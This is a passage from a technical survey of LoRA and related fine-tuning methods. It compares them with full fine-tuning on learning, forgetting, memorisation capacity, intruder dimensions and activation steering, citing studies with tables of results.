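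Zeng and Lee extend the result to ReLU networks by also training each unit's constant term. Large enough constants keep every unit in a layer active, so the layer becomes a plain matrix multiplication. Several frozen layers can then together match one layer of a target network. If there are M frozen layers for every target layer, and both networks have width D, rank D/M is enough to match the target exactly. A frozen network with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 could therefore match almost any two-layer network of that width at rank 256. The corrections would have about twice as many trained numbers as the target has weights.

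The construction works even if the frozen weights are random, so LoRA can in principle add an operation the network never had. But the construction mostly overrides the frozen network instead of building on it.

Zeng and Lee prove that a low-rank adapter can make a frozen transformer match another of the same size if the adapter's rank is half the embedding width. In Mistral that rank would be 2,048, at which the correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has as many trained numbers as the matrix itself. A lower rank is enough if the frozen model is already close to the target. The proof leaves out the connections that carry the residual stream past each layer, so it doesn't strictly apply to real language models. It also doesn't guarantee that training will find the right corrections.

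### Learning less and forgetting less

In practice, LoRA can fall well short of full fine-tuning. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared the two by training Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics. Some runs continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of Python programs or mathematical web pages. Others used instruction tuning, with 73 million tokens of questions and answers for code and 103 million for mathematics. LoRA corrected every matrix in every layer, and the researchers searched for the best learning rate (the size of the training steps) for each method.

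They measured learning with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and with GSM8K's grade-school word problems. To measure forgetting, they averaged the scores on three tests of common sense and school science. In each cell below, the first number is the score on the new skill and the second is the average on the older ones, both in per cent:

| Training | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
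|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 16.2 / 63.5 | 19.6 / 62.6 | 22.4 / 61.7 | 26.3 / 54.5 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 15.8 / 63.7 | 16.3 / 62.7 | 20.2 / 61.6 | 29.3 / 61.8 |
| Code, instruction tuning | 35.8 / 65.2 | 41.7 / 63.2 | 49.8 / 63.1 | 49.7 / 44.6 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 58.0 / 61.6 | 62.4 / 60.8 | 62.5 / 59.9 | 64.2 / 59.0 |

The first two rows show results after training on 20 billion tokens. The last two show results after four passes through the data, except for full fine-tuning on code, where the result is from eight passes, when it scored best.

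In continued pretraining, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning at every rank, and the gap grew with more data. On code, rank 256 needed 20 billion tokens to do about as well as full fine-tuning with 4 billion. On mathematics, rank 16 scored no better after 20 billion tokens than after a quarter of a billion. In instruction tuning, rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on code, and rank 64 came close on mathematics. Biderman and colleagues suggest that mathematics needs a lower rank than code because English word problems are closer to what Llama had already learned.

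A model that changes less will usually forget less, so the forgetting scores alone don't show an advantage for LoRA. The best evidence of an advantage comes from instruction tuning on code, where LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as full fine-tuning and kept far more of the model's older skills. There was no such benefit for mathematics. In continued pretraining, LoRA at rank 256 forgot about as much as full fine-tuning and learned much less.

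Biderman and colleagues also looked at how full fine-tuning changed the weights during continued pretraining on code. In one query matrix, it took more than 1,500 of the 4,096 possible directions to account for 90 per cent of the change. After only 250 million tokens, the changes had ranks 10 to 100 times typical LoRA ranks. This may help explain why LoRA learned less, but it doesn't prove that the task needs a high rank. Adding slight random noise to a matrix also produces a high-rank change, and Biderman and colleagues accept that a low-rank solution may exist even if full fine-tuning doesn't find it.

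### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a more optimistic account. It also reports that LoRA does worse in settings that resemble pretraining. But on the smaller datasets that companies typically use after pretraining, it finds that LoRA learns as much from each example as full fine-tuning and ends up just as good, provided that LoRA is applied to all the layers, especially the feed-forward ones, and the data doesn't contain more information than the adapter can hold.

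The experiments used several Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and ranks from 1 to 512. In the main experiments, each model trained for one pass over a dataset of instructions or worked reasoning. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning improved at nearly the same rate. Low-rank adapters kept up at first, then kept learning but more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner they slowed.

Thinking Machines Lab measured how well its models predicted text, while Biderman and colleagues tested whether their models' programs ran and answers were right. Biderman and colleagues also used a single base model and trained on the instruction data for up to 16 passes.

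The two studies also used different values of α/r, the factor that scales LoRA's product BA. Biderman and colleagues set α to twice the rank, which keeps this factor at 2, and found that smaller values of α made rank 256 worse at every learning rate they tried. Thinking Machines Lab kept α at 32, so the factor was 1/8 at rank 256, and could not improve on this setting. Neither study explains the conflict, but it means a poor result at high rank may come from the settings.

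LoRA may fall short of full fine-tuning for reasons other than its low rank. On one small dataset, the gap grew when each training step averaged over more examples, and a higher rank didn't help. Thinking Machines Lab suspects that the product BA is harder to train than a single matrix.

### Capacity in bits

Whether an adapter can hold a dataset depends on how much information fits into each trained number. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured this in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* by training adapters to memorise random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to specify, so a sequence contains 704 bits.

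After training, the researchers added up the model's surprise over each sequence, in bits. If the surprise had fallen from 704 bits to 100, the adapter had stored 604 bits. If it was higher than random guessing would give, they counted zero bits as stored. They repeated this with more and more sequences until the total stored stopped growing, and took the highest total as the adapter's capacity. As a check, they tested the models on 1,024 sequences that weren't in the training data. The average reduction in surprise on these was always below a quarter of a bit.

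Most of the tests used a small frozen model with 2.2 million weights:

| What they trained | Trained numbers | Bits per trained number |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA, rank 16, all matrices | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA, rank 5, feed-forward only | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA, rank 3, all matrices | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA, rank 8, attention only | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| LoRA, rank 1, all matrices | 12,000 | 2.39 |
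| Soft prompt, 190 vectors | 36,000 | 0.19 |

These figures are lower bounds, because the totals were still rising by 2 to 7 per cent each time the training length doubled. Rank-1 adapters on two larger Qwen models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained number after shorter training.

An adapter on the feed-forward layers stored one and a half times as much as an adapter on the attention layers with about the same number of trained parameters. In a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, it stored more than four times as much. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because a feed-forward correction changes the activations at a position directly, while an attention correction works through averages over earlier positions. Biderman and colleagues and Thinking Machines Lab also found that adapting only the attention layers worked worse.

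The soft prompt's figure is very low, but it comes from one run on a tiny model. With Llama 3.1 8B, Kuratov and colleagues fitted about 4,500 bits of random words into one vector of 4,096 numbers, or 1.1 bits per number. That vector had to store only one text, compared with 64 sequences at once for the soft prompt's 190 vectors.

### From rank to bits

These figures make it possible to estimate how much an adapter can hold. For Mistral 7B at rank 16, with LoRA on every matrix, the calculation has three steps:

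1. At rank 1, LoRA trains 26,624 numbers in the four attention matrices of each layer and 55,296 in the three feed-forward matrices, or 81,920 altogether.
2. Over 32 layers and at rank 16, this makes 81,920 × 32 × 16, or about 42 million trained numbers.
3. At 2 bits each, they can hold about 84 million bits, or 10.5 megabytes.

A random ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits to specify. By this estimate, the adapter has room for 2.5 million of them, not counting the names.

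The same calculation helps explain some of Biderman and colleagues' results. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that memorising ordinary text takes at most about 1 bit per token. At that rate, the 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining would contain up to 20 billion bits. A rank-256 adapter on Llama-2-7B has about 640 million trained numbers, which could hold roughly 1.3 to 2.2 billion bits. LoRA could not have stored all that text, although a model doesn't need to memorise its training text to learn from it.

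After instruction tuning on code, a rank-16 adapter scored 36 per cent and full fine-tuning scored 50, but capacity doesn't explain the gap. The 73 million tokens would take up at most about 73 million bits, and the adapter has room for at least 80 million. Low rank must have limited the model in some other way, perhaps by restricting which operations it could learn or by making training less effective.

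### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning seems to need very little capacity. Thinking Machines Lab found that even rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning when models learned mathematics from rewards for correct answers. The lab had predicted this because each reward only marks an attempt as right or wrong, which provides about 1 bit of information. One experiment had about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so training supplied at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million trained parameters.

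Tan and colleagues measured how much models store about their training examples under supervised training and reinforcement learning. They trained rank-4 adapters on 2,000 three-digit additions, either on the correct answers or with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and rewards the correct ones. Both methods raised accuracy from 77 per cent to about 94 per cent. They then compared how much training had raised the probability of the 2,000 answers with how much it had raised the probability of answers to other additions, correcting for any difference in difficulty between the two sets. Supervised training had stored about 193 bits specific to its examples, and reinforcement learning about 57.

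Both amounts are tiny for an adapter with 2.2 million trained parameters. The reinforcement learning figure is above zero because the model already got most additions right, so training repeatedly rewarded those exact answers.

The difference between supervised training and reinforcement learning was much larger for facts the model couldn't have known. Tan and colleagues hid secrets, such as a user's random two-digit code, in the training data for another task. Supervised training stored 92 per cent of the information in the two-digit codes and 60 per cent of that in eight-digit ones, while reinforcement learning stored none. Even when a two-digit code appeared 64 times in the data, the model guessed it at most 10 times in 1,536 attempts, and it never guessed an eight-digit one. Reinforcement learning of this kind can therefore hardly teach a new fact, whatever the adapter's rank, because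 the model has to produce the answer before it can get a reward.

### Capacity in facts

Another way to measure capacity is to count the facts a model can recall. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on phone numbers for invented people and on false statements such as "Paris is in Italy". They used ranks from 2 to 1,024 and up to 20,000 tokens of facts, with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. A phone number counted as recalled only if the model reproduced it exactly.

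Adapters with higher ranks stored more facts. At any rank, recall stayed high up to a certain amount of data and then fell sharply. But the tokens stored per trained parameter peaked around rank 4 and declined at higher ranks. Tan and colleagues instead found that capacity per trained parameter rose from rank 1 to rank 16.

Differences in test design probably explain much of this conflict. Tan and colleagues gave every adapter more data than it could hold and trained it for a long time. Back and colleagues stopped at 20,000 tokens, so once an adapter is large enough to hold them all, making it larger only makes it look less efficient. Even at 17 bits per token, 20,000 tokens contain at most 340,000 bits. A rank-2 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B should have room for about 10 million, so the adapters must have failed for some reason other than a lack of space.

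One likely reason is too little training on each fact. In a further test, Back and colleagues trained one rank-32 adapter on a 64,000-token phone book, which was more than it could reliably recall. They then split the phone book among eight rank-4 adapters with the same total number of trained parameters. Recall stayed high as long as the right adapter was active for each question. But training lasted 1,500 steps of 8 examples, so if an entry takes about 25 tokens, the large adapter saw each one fewer than five times. A small adapter trained for the same number of steps would have seen each of its entries nearly 40 times. Repetition also mattered in Tan and colleagues' experiment, where supervised training stored only 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit secret that appeared once in the data, but 23.8 bits if it appeared 16 times.

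Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured both surprise and recall in *How LoRA Remembers?*. They found that the average reduction in surprise per token follows a power law, rising with rank and falling with the length of the text. This formula fits their data closely but does little to predict recall, because a few hard tokens can make a recitation fail, as they did with Tarasov and colleagues' stored texts.

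If the model always picks the most probable token, it is certain to get a token right once that token's probability exceeds one half, since no other token can then be more probable. Ordinary training keeps working on tokens that have already passed this point. Xu and colleagues therefore developed a method that concentrates on those that haven't. These are the percentages of phone numbers recalled exactly, with one version of the method:

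| Rank | Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | Llama 3.1 8B, focused | Qwen3-8B, ordinary | Qwen3-8B, focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 18.7 | 34.0 | 37.5 | 37.8 |
| 16 | 37.8 | 70.7 | 84.8 | 86.5 |
| 64 | 59.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

For Llama, the training method mattered about as much as a fourfold increase in rank. The training method mattered even more when Qwen had to memorise long texts. With ordinary training, the share of correct tokens stayed at about 40 per cent when the rank rose from 32 to 128. Another version of the focused method reached 100 per cent at rank 128. The number of facts recalled therefore depends on the training method as well as the adapter, and an adapter that fails to recall facts may still have had the capacity to store them.

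### What storage shows

Memorising random data is good evidence that LoRA can teach a model new facts, because the model can't already have learned that data. The same reasoning applies to the random words that Kuratov and colleagues stored in a vector.

A model can memorise a random sequence by linking each stretch of tokens to what comes next, as in a lookup table, and random data has no rule that would help with other sequences. Memorising it is therefore not evidence that the adapter has learned a new operation. Tan and colleagues also found that storage hardly depends on what the frozen model can do. An adapter on a network with random weights stored only 0.71 bits per trained number, because the network's output scores were too small to make any token more than about 2 per cent likely. Once they also trained a single number that scaled up those scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per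 trained number, compared with 2.96 for a pretrained model with the same addition.

A model may struggle to use a fact even after an adapter has stored it. Back and colleagues trained adapters on the introductions of 15 recent research papers and asked questions that tested recall, understanding and inference. Another model marked the answers out of 10. Llama scored 3.2 after training on the original text and 5.9 after training on 40 questions and answers about each paper. Training on both, along with summaries and rewritten versions, raised the score to 6.8. Some of the improvement may come from practice with the question format, but the form of the training data clearly matters, as well as whether the adapter has room for the facts.

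A new operation, by contrast, may need very little capacity. Changing one output weight was enough to make the small network from earlier compute XOR. To show that a model has learned a new operation, we have to test it on cases that training didn't cover. LoRA improved Llama's scores on two such tests, HumanEval and GSM8K, but Llama's pretraining data probably included programs and word problems, so LoRA may have elicited or strengthened skills it already had. The rank-1 LoRA that learned to count is clearer evidence, because Petrov and colleagues knew every task their model had been trained on.

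## What low-rank training leaves in the weights

Testing a model on new cases can show that training taught it something, but not which changes in the weights were responsible. Researchers have looked for those changes by comparing weight matrices before and after training. LoRA often leaves a strong new direction in a matrix, called an intruder dimension, while full fine-tuning usually doesn't. An intruder dimension could be the new reader that a new concept needs, but finding one doesn't show that it is.

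### A weight matrix as a ranked list

Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple steps:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Singular value decomposition breaks a weight matrix into a list of steps, ordered from strongest to weakest. Each step takes the dot product of the input with an input direction v, multiplies the result by a strength σ, and writes it along an output direction u. The strengths are the singular values, and the directions are the singular vectors. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The decomposition of a rank-r LoRA update has at most r steps.

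For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) turns an input (x, y) into (3x, y). Its list has two steps, with strengths 3 and 1. The table shows what happens after adding a rank-one update that reads and writes along the same direction:

| Update | New rows | Strengths | Leading direction written |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0), (0, 1) | 3 and 1 | (1, 0) |
| Strength 4 along (0, 1) | (3, 0), (0, 5) | 5 and 3 | (0, 1) |
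| Strength 1.5 along the diagonal | (3.75, 0.75), (0.75, 1.75) | 4 and 1.5 | (0.95, 0.32) |
| Strength 4.8 along the diagonal | (5.4, 2.4), (2.4, 3.4) | 7 and 1.8 | (0.83, 0.55) |

The update along (0, 1) strengthens an existing direction until it becomes the leading one. The diagonal update turns the leading direction towards the diagonal, which was not one of the original directions.

In two dimensions, any direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.71 with one of the two original directions, but in 4,096 dimensions, a direction can have a similarity as low as 1/64, or about 0.016, with every original direction. A strong update to a large matrix can therefore produce a top-ranked direction that resembles none of the original ones.

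### Where intruders appear

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, named these directions intruder dimensions. They compared each of the ten leading singular vectors of each fine-tuned matrix with every singular vector of the original matrix. They counted a vector as an intruder if its highest cosine similarity was below a threshold, and they tried a range of thresholds because no single value is obviously right. The comparison uses a matrix's output directions, not its input directions.

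The researchers trained RoBERTa-base, a model similar to BERT, on six classification tasks. They also examined LLaMA-7B models trained to follow instructions and the Llama-2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained on code and mathematics. In RoBERTa, LoRA consistently produced intruders up to rank 16. In Llama-2, it produced them up to at least rank 256, although a mathematics model with rank 2,048 had none. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had intruders among their ten leading directions, even at thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9, which make it easier for a direction to count as one. Code was a partial exception, because further down the lists full fine-tuning had produced about as many intruders as LoRA.

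Xie and Alanwar found the opposite trend in Mistral 7B, where the share of matrices with an intruder rose from 49 per cent at rank 8 to 91 per cent at rank 256. The learning rate may explain much of the conflict. Shuttleworth and colleagues lowered the learning rate as the rank rose in their RoBERTa experiments, while Xie and Alanwar kept it the same. In both studies, higher learning rates produced more intruders.

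The scaling factor α matters too. When Shuttleworth and colleagues fixed α at 8 instead of setting it to twice the rank, intruders appeared at every rank, and the models forgot more while doing about equally well on their new tasks. The number of intruders fell sharply when they froze A and trained only B. They suggest that multiplying two trained matrices exaggerates the differences in strength between directions, so a few dominate.

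### Shrinking an intruder

In RoBERTa models trained at different learning rates, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting, measured by how badly the models predicted text like their original training data. The correlation was weaker in Llama-2, at 0.59. A high learning rate could cause both intruders and forgetting, so Shuttleworth and colleagues also changed the intruders directly. They took the strongest intruder in each matrix that had one and reduced its singular value, without retraining the model. Some of their results, as percentage changes from the fine-tuned model:

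| Model, task and rank | Accuracy, strength cut by 30% | Forgetting, strength cut by 30% | Accuracy, strength cut by 70% | Forgetting, strength cut by 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, whether one sentence follows from another, rank 1 | −0.6 | −11.0 | −8.3 | −14.5 |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions, rank 8 | 0.0 | −33.2 | −1.6 | −50.6 |
| Llama-2, mathematics, rank 16 | −2.7 | −28.2 | −15.0 | −46.5 |
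| Llama-2, mathematics, rank 256 | +0.5 | −15.5 | −0.1 | −33.3 |
| Llama-2, code, rank 16 | −0.1 | −13.2 | −1.6 | −37.5 |

Shrinking the intruder dimensions restored part of the model's earlier ability to predict text. Moderate shrinking reduced accuracy on the new task only slightly, but heavy shrinking sometimes reduced it a lot. The intruder dimensions therefore held some of what the model had learned, but they were larger than the task required.

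Making the intruders stronger increased forgetting. Shrinking a neighbouring original direction in RoBERTa also increased it, so the benefit of shrinking intruders did not come simply from weakening a strong direction. But this comparison can't show whether intruders do more damage than other parts of a LoRA update of the same size.

Intruders can also accumulate. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, adding each LoRA update to the weights before starting the next. Each task added new intruders, and the LoRA models lost earlier skills faster than a fully fine-tuned model, especially at low ranks. So although LoRA usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, that advantage can disappear when a model is trained repeatedly.

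### The strength at which an intruder appears

Xie and Alanwar derived a formula for how strong an update must be to create an intruder. For a square matrix, the critical strength is

θ = 1/φ(z), where φ(z) is the average of z/(z² − σᵢ²) over all the singular values σᵢ

and z is a number slightly above the largest singular value. The formula needs only the original weights, and it assumes that the update points in a random direction relative to them. Dividing θ by the update's largest singular value gives the factor by which someone would have to multiply the update for an intruder to appear. If θ is 6 and the update's largest singular value is 4, the factor is 1.5, so the update as trained should not create an intruder.

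To test this, they scaled 18 trained adapters for seven base models up and down and recorded the strength at which the first intruder appeared in each matrix, using a similarity threshold of 0.5. The predicted strength was within a factor of two of the measured strength in 82.2 per cent of 9,840 cases.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing the adapter's median measured strength for every matrix would have been right in 83 per cent of cases, although finding the median requires taking the measurements first. The choice of z also matters, since moving it from 0.01 to 3 per cent above the largest singular value typically changed θ by a factor of more than two.

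Other results are better evidence for the theory. The formula correctly ranked pairs of matrices, one with an intruder at the trained strength and one without, 89 per cent of the time on average. A version that combined two estimates of where a matrix's main singular values end was within a factor of two in 98 per cent of cases. Xie and Alanwar chose this combination after seeing the results on their own adapters, but it then succeeded in 99.7 per cent of cases on six adapters trained by others.

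Real intruders tend to appear at strengths 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted, partly because trained updates don't point in random directions. Using their measured overlap with the original directions raised the typical ratio of measured to predicted strength from 0.80 to 0.90. The formula also considers only the update's strongest direction, but a rank-r update has up to r directions that could become intruders. Using whichever should become an intruder first raised the ratio to 0.95, close enough to 1 that the remaining gap could be measurement error.

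The theory also explains why full fine-tuning rarely creates intruders. Full fine-tuning spread its updates over about 385 directions in a Qwen model and about 345 in a Llama model, and the strongest direction was typically 100 to 200 times too weak to create an intruder.

Xie and Alanwar then tested whether intruders do more damage than other changes of the same size. They amplified an adapter either only in the matrices where they predicted intruders or only in the others, keeping the total size of the change equal. In Mistral, perplexity on ordinary text rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they amplified the matrices with predicted intruders, and to 39 when they amplified the others. The choice of matrices mattered much less in Qwen and Llama, where the damage differed by a factor of only about 1.5.

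### Forgetting less while learning as much

Halving the learning rate removed most of the intruders from Xie and Alanwar's rank-256 Mistral adapter. The share of matrices with one fell from 91 to 27 per cent, and perplexity on ordinary text rose by 1.12 instead of 4.71. Accuracy on GSM8K increased from 64.6 to 68.8 per cent, so most of the intruders were evidently unnecessary for learning mathematics.

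Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, added a penalty for changing the LoRA weights that matter most to a model's older abilities. With Llama-3.2-3B, this raised average accuracy on three older tasks from 60.9 to 64.9 per cent, while the GSM8K score fell only from 24.8 to 24.0. They used data from the same three tasks to estimate which weights mattered, and this may have inflated the result. A simple penalty on the size of all changes raised accuracy on the older tasks to 63.3 per cent without lowering the GSM8K score. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making smaller changes.

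LoRA's starting point also affects how much a model forgets. In *Least but not Last*, Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026) started LoRA from some of the original matrix's singular directions instead of random ones. They trained an image classifier on 11 new datasets and measured how much accuracy it lost on its original one. The average loss was 2.6 percentage points when LoRA started from directions of intermediate strength, 6.5 when it started from the strongest directions, and 8.8 with ordinary LoRA. Average accuracy on the new datasets was about 89 per cent in all three cases.

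*VeFA* (Wang, Gu and Huang, 2025) uses a more restrictive method that prevents training from adding new output directions. The method multiplies each entry of a layer's input by a trained factor and then applies the frozen matrix, so the output stays within the directions that matrix could already produce. With CLIP trained on seven image datasets with 16 examples per class, the method averaged 89.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 88.3 for LoRA. Accuracy on datasets the model had not been trained on fell by an average of 0.1 points with this method and 4.5 with LoRA. On language tasks with RoBERTa-base, the method scored slightly lower than LoRA, at 85.2 against 86.7. New output directions were therefore not essential for the image and language tasks, although these tasks may have been close to what the models already knew.

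Intruders may not fully explain forgetting. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) relates forgetting to the angle between the directions that different tasks use. Its theory predicts that forgetting hardly depends on LoRA's rank when those directions are nearly at right angles, but this held only approximately on real benchmarks.

### Whether an intruder is a new reader

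An intruder can appear without the model learning a new concept. Shuttleworth and colleagues point out that adding a strong enough random vector to a matrix should create one. Xie and Alanwar added strong, untrained rank-one updates in random directions to about 24 Qwen matrices, and intruders appeared in all of them.

A new reader can also appear without an intruder. In the earlier XOR network, changing one output weight made the output layer read q for the first time, but that layer has only one output, so it can't acquire a new direction to write. VeFA can also change what a layer reads. If a row of the matrix is (1, 1), tripling the second input entry has the same effect as changing the row to (1, 3), which responds most strongly to a different direction. The intruder test would be a poor way to find such changes because it compares only the directions a layer writes.

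Even the direction an intruder writes may be less new than the name suggests, because it is usually a new mixture of directions the matrix could already write. Wang and colleagues use a stricter definition that requires an intruder to lie mostly outside the space of the original matrix's main directions. They also object that reordering a network's hidden units can change the cosine similarities without changing what the network does. This matters less for ordinary fine-tuning, which starts from the original weights and keeps the units in order.

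Full fine-tuning is no worse than LoRA at teaching skills, so not every new skill needs an intruder. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa scored 87.5 per cent with full fine-tuning and 87.0 with rank-8 LoRA. *Beyond LoRA* (2026) compared 11 fine-tuning methods across ten models and found that none was clearly best on new tasks. Full fine-tuning may well create new readers, but it spreads its changes over hundreds of directions, so no single direction has to be among the strongest.

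Treating a singular vector as a concept has a more basic problem. Singular vectors must be at right angles to one another, and a matrix can't have more of them than it has dimensions, but features can overlap and outnumber the dimensions. For example, a small network might represent five features as the corners of a regular pentagon in a two-dimensional space. SVD describes its weight matrix with two output directions of equal strength, and any other perpendicular pair would do equally well. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the correct breakdown of such a network has a separate rank-one piece for each feature.

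*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) argues that SVD can't identify mechanisms that share dimensions or span several layers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks each matrix into more pieces than it has rows or columns, and chooses them by their effects on the model's output. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that researchers are still evaluating how well such methods scale and what the pieces mean.

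*Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (2026) notes, however, that the words a singular vector makes more likely often form a recognisable group. An intruder might therefore sometimes correspond to a concept, but researchers would have to check what it reads and does. Ward and colleagues' experiment on backtracking tests more directly for a new reader, because it compared how a model responded to the same direction before and after fine-tuning.

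## Insertion and weight training compared on the same tasks

Comparing a model's responses before and after training can reveal a new reader, but it can't show whether the task needed one. To find that out, researchers can try insertion and weight training on the same task and compare the results. The two methods often perform similarly on pretrained models, and the interpretation of that similarity depends on what the model could already do.

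### A new word or a LoRA for a writing style

Park and colleagues taught Mistral 7B two styles: answers under 50 words, and answers simple enough for schoolchildren. For each style they trained a new word and, separately, a rank-8 LoRA on the query and value matrices. Both methods used the same 1,030 questions, the same preferred and rejected answers, and the same loss and learning rate. The new word appeared in a request at the end of each question. The LoRA model's prompt contained only the question, because the model was supposed to answer in the new style by default.

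| Method | Average words, short style | Gap closed | Simplicity score (1–10), child-friendly style | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 303.1 | 0% | 3.0 | 0% |
| Preferred answers | 41.2 | 100% | 7.5 | 100% |
| Written instruction | 54.7 | 94.8% | 6.9 | 85.7% |
| New word | 53.0 | 95.5% | 6.1 | 69.2% |
| LoRA | 346.3 | −16.5% | 5.7 | 60.3% |
| Both new words together | 81.7 | 84.5% | 4.1 | 23.4% |

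The LoRA for short answers increased the average answer length. On some questions, the model repeated the same sentences until it reached the 2,000-token limit. The median answer had only 75.5 words, which closes 86.9 per cent of the gap between the original model's average length and that of the preferred answers, although this compares a median with two averages.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that they did not search for the best LoRA settings. A learning rate that suits the new word's 4,096 trained numbers may be wrong for LoRA's 3.4 million, and the looping suggests that training damaged the model, not that a rank-8 update is too small to shorten answers. The result is decent evidence that a new word is easier to train without tuning the settings, but no evidence that it can teach more than LoRA can.

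The comparison also doesn't show that either method taught Mistral anything. A written instruction produced short answers about as well as the new word did, and it produced child-friendly answers better than both trained methods, so the model could already write in both styles.

### Steering that depends on the input

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report a much closer match with full fine-tuning in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*. They added a trained shift to the residual stream after every layer and tested it on six tasks, including yes-or-no questions, school science and mathematical word problems. Their average results across the tasks were within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, depending on the model, and they trained only about 0.04 per cent as many parameters.

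However, the shift varies with the current state of the stream, h. In the linear version, it equals W₂W₁h. The rows of W₁ are trained readers, like the rows of A in LoRA. The method works like an adapter, although Adila and colleagues call it steering.

The shift must depend on the input to imitate a weight change. Suppose a layer multiplies h by a matrix W. Changing W by ΔW changes the result by ΔWh, while shifting h by δ changes it by Wδ. The two changes match only if Wδ = ΔWh, and since ΔWh varies with h, δ must vary too. A fixed δ can imitate the weight change only on inputs for which ΔWh is about the same.

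Adila and colleagues also tested the fixed version, with one trained vector per layer. These are the average differences from full fine-tuning, in percentage points:

| Model | Fixed vectors | Input-dependent, rank 1 | Input-dependent, rank 8 | LoRA, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.6 | −2.8 | −0.2 | −2.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −4.7 | −1.5 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | −3.4 | −2.4 | −0.9 | +0.8 |

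In Llama 3.1 8B, fixed vectors scored 1.7 points below full fine-tuning. So true insertion came fairly close, and a few readers per layer made up most of the difference.

The differences were larger on some tasks than on average. On ListOps, which asks for the value of nested operations on lists of digits, Qwen3 4B scored 77.1 per cent with full fine-tuning and 65.3 with fixed vectors. One reader per layer didn't help (63.6), but eight raised the score to 74.0. This is the best sign in the study that a task needed new readers, though the gap was under 2 points in Llama 3.2 1B. Some of the close results mean little because neither method taught the model much. On Winogrande, a test with two options per question, Gemma scored 51.4 per cent with both fixed vectors and full fine-tuning, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

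### What each kind of change can express

Adila and colleagues prove that their kind of steering and fine-tuning can express different functions. They consider a layer that outputs x + W₂F(x), where x is the stream, F(x) is the set of feed-forward activations, and W₂ is the layer's output matrix. Fine-tuning W₂ changes the contribution of F(x) but not x. Steering after the layer multiplies the whole sum, so it can't change the two parts separately. Using both methods makes almost any linear combination of x and F(x) possible.

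For example, let x be a single number, F(x) = ReLU(x) and W₂ = 1. The layer turns 2 into 4 and −2 into −2. Suppose someone wants the absolute value, which is 2 in both cases.

- Fine-tuning W₂ can correct the output for 2 but not for −2, where ReLU(x) is zero.
- Steering multiplies both outputs by the same number, so 4 and −2 can't both become 2.
- A fixed vector adds the same constant to both, which can't make them equal either.
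- Setting W₂ to −2 makes both outputs −2, and multiplying by −1 then makes both 2.

The proof keeps F fixed, but full fine-tuning can also change the weights inside F. Adding a unit that computes ReLU(−x) would be enough to produce the absolute value without steering. This kind of steering trains a matrix, so the proposition compares two kinds of weight training and doesn't show that a fixed vector can do something fine-tuning can't.

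Training steering and a LoRA together gave little benefit at first, because both learned to write along the same directions. Adila and colleagues then forced the two to write at right angles to each other. With this change, the combination scored 88.5 per cent on yes-or-no questions with Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 86.2 for steering alone and 84.7 for a rank-8 LoRA alone. But a rank-16 LoRA, with slightly more trained parameters than the combination, scored 88.4. Across the experiment's nine pairs of model and task, the combination did better than the rank-16 LoRA in five and worse in three, and its average was 0.4 points lower. Combining the two methods has a theoretical advantage, but it has made little practical difference so far.

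### Five hundred concepts

Hewitt and colleagues took the five specific concepts they trained words for from AxBench, which also allows a much larger comparison of insertion and weight training. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in a small Gemma 2 model and two in a larger one. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that featured it, and Gemma wrote 72 ordinary answers. The models then had to work the concept into their answers to unrelated instructions. A judge model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for presence of the concept, relevance and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

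| Method | Small model, layer 10 | Large model, layer 31 | Average of all layers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.698 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
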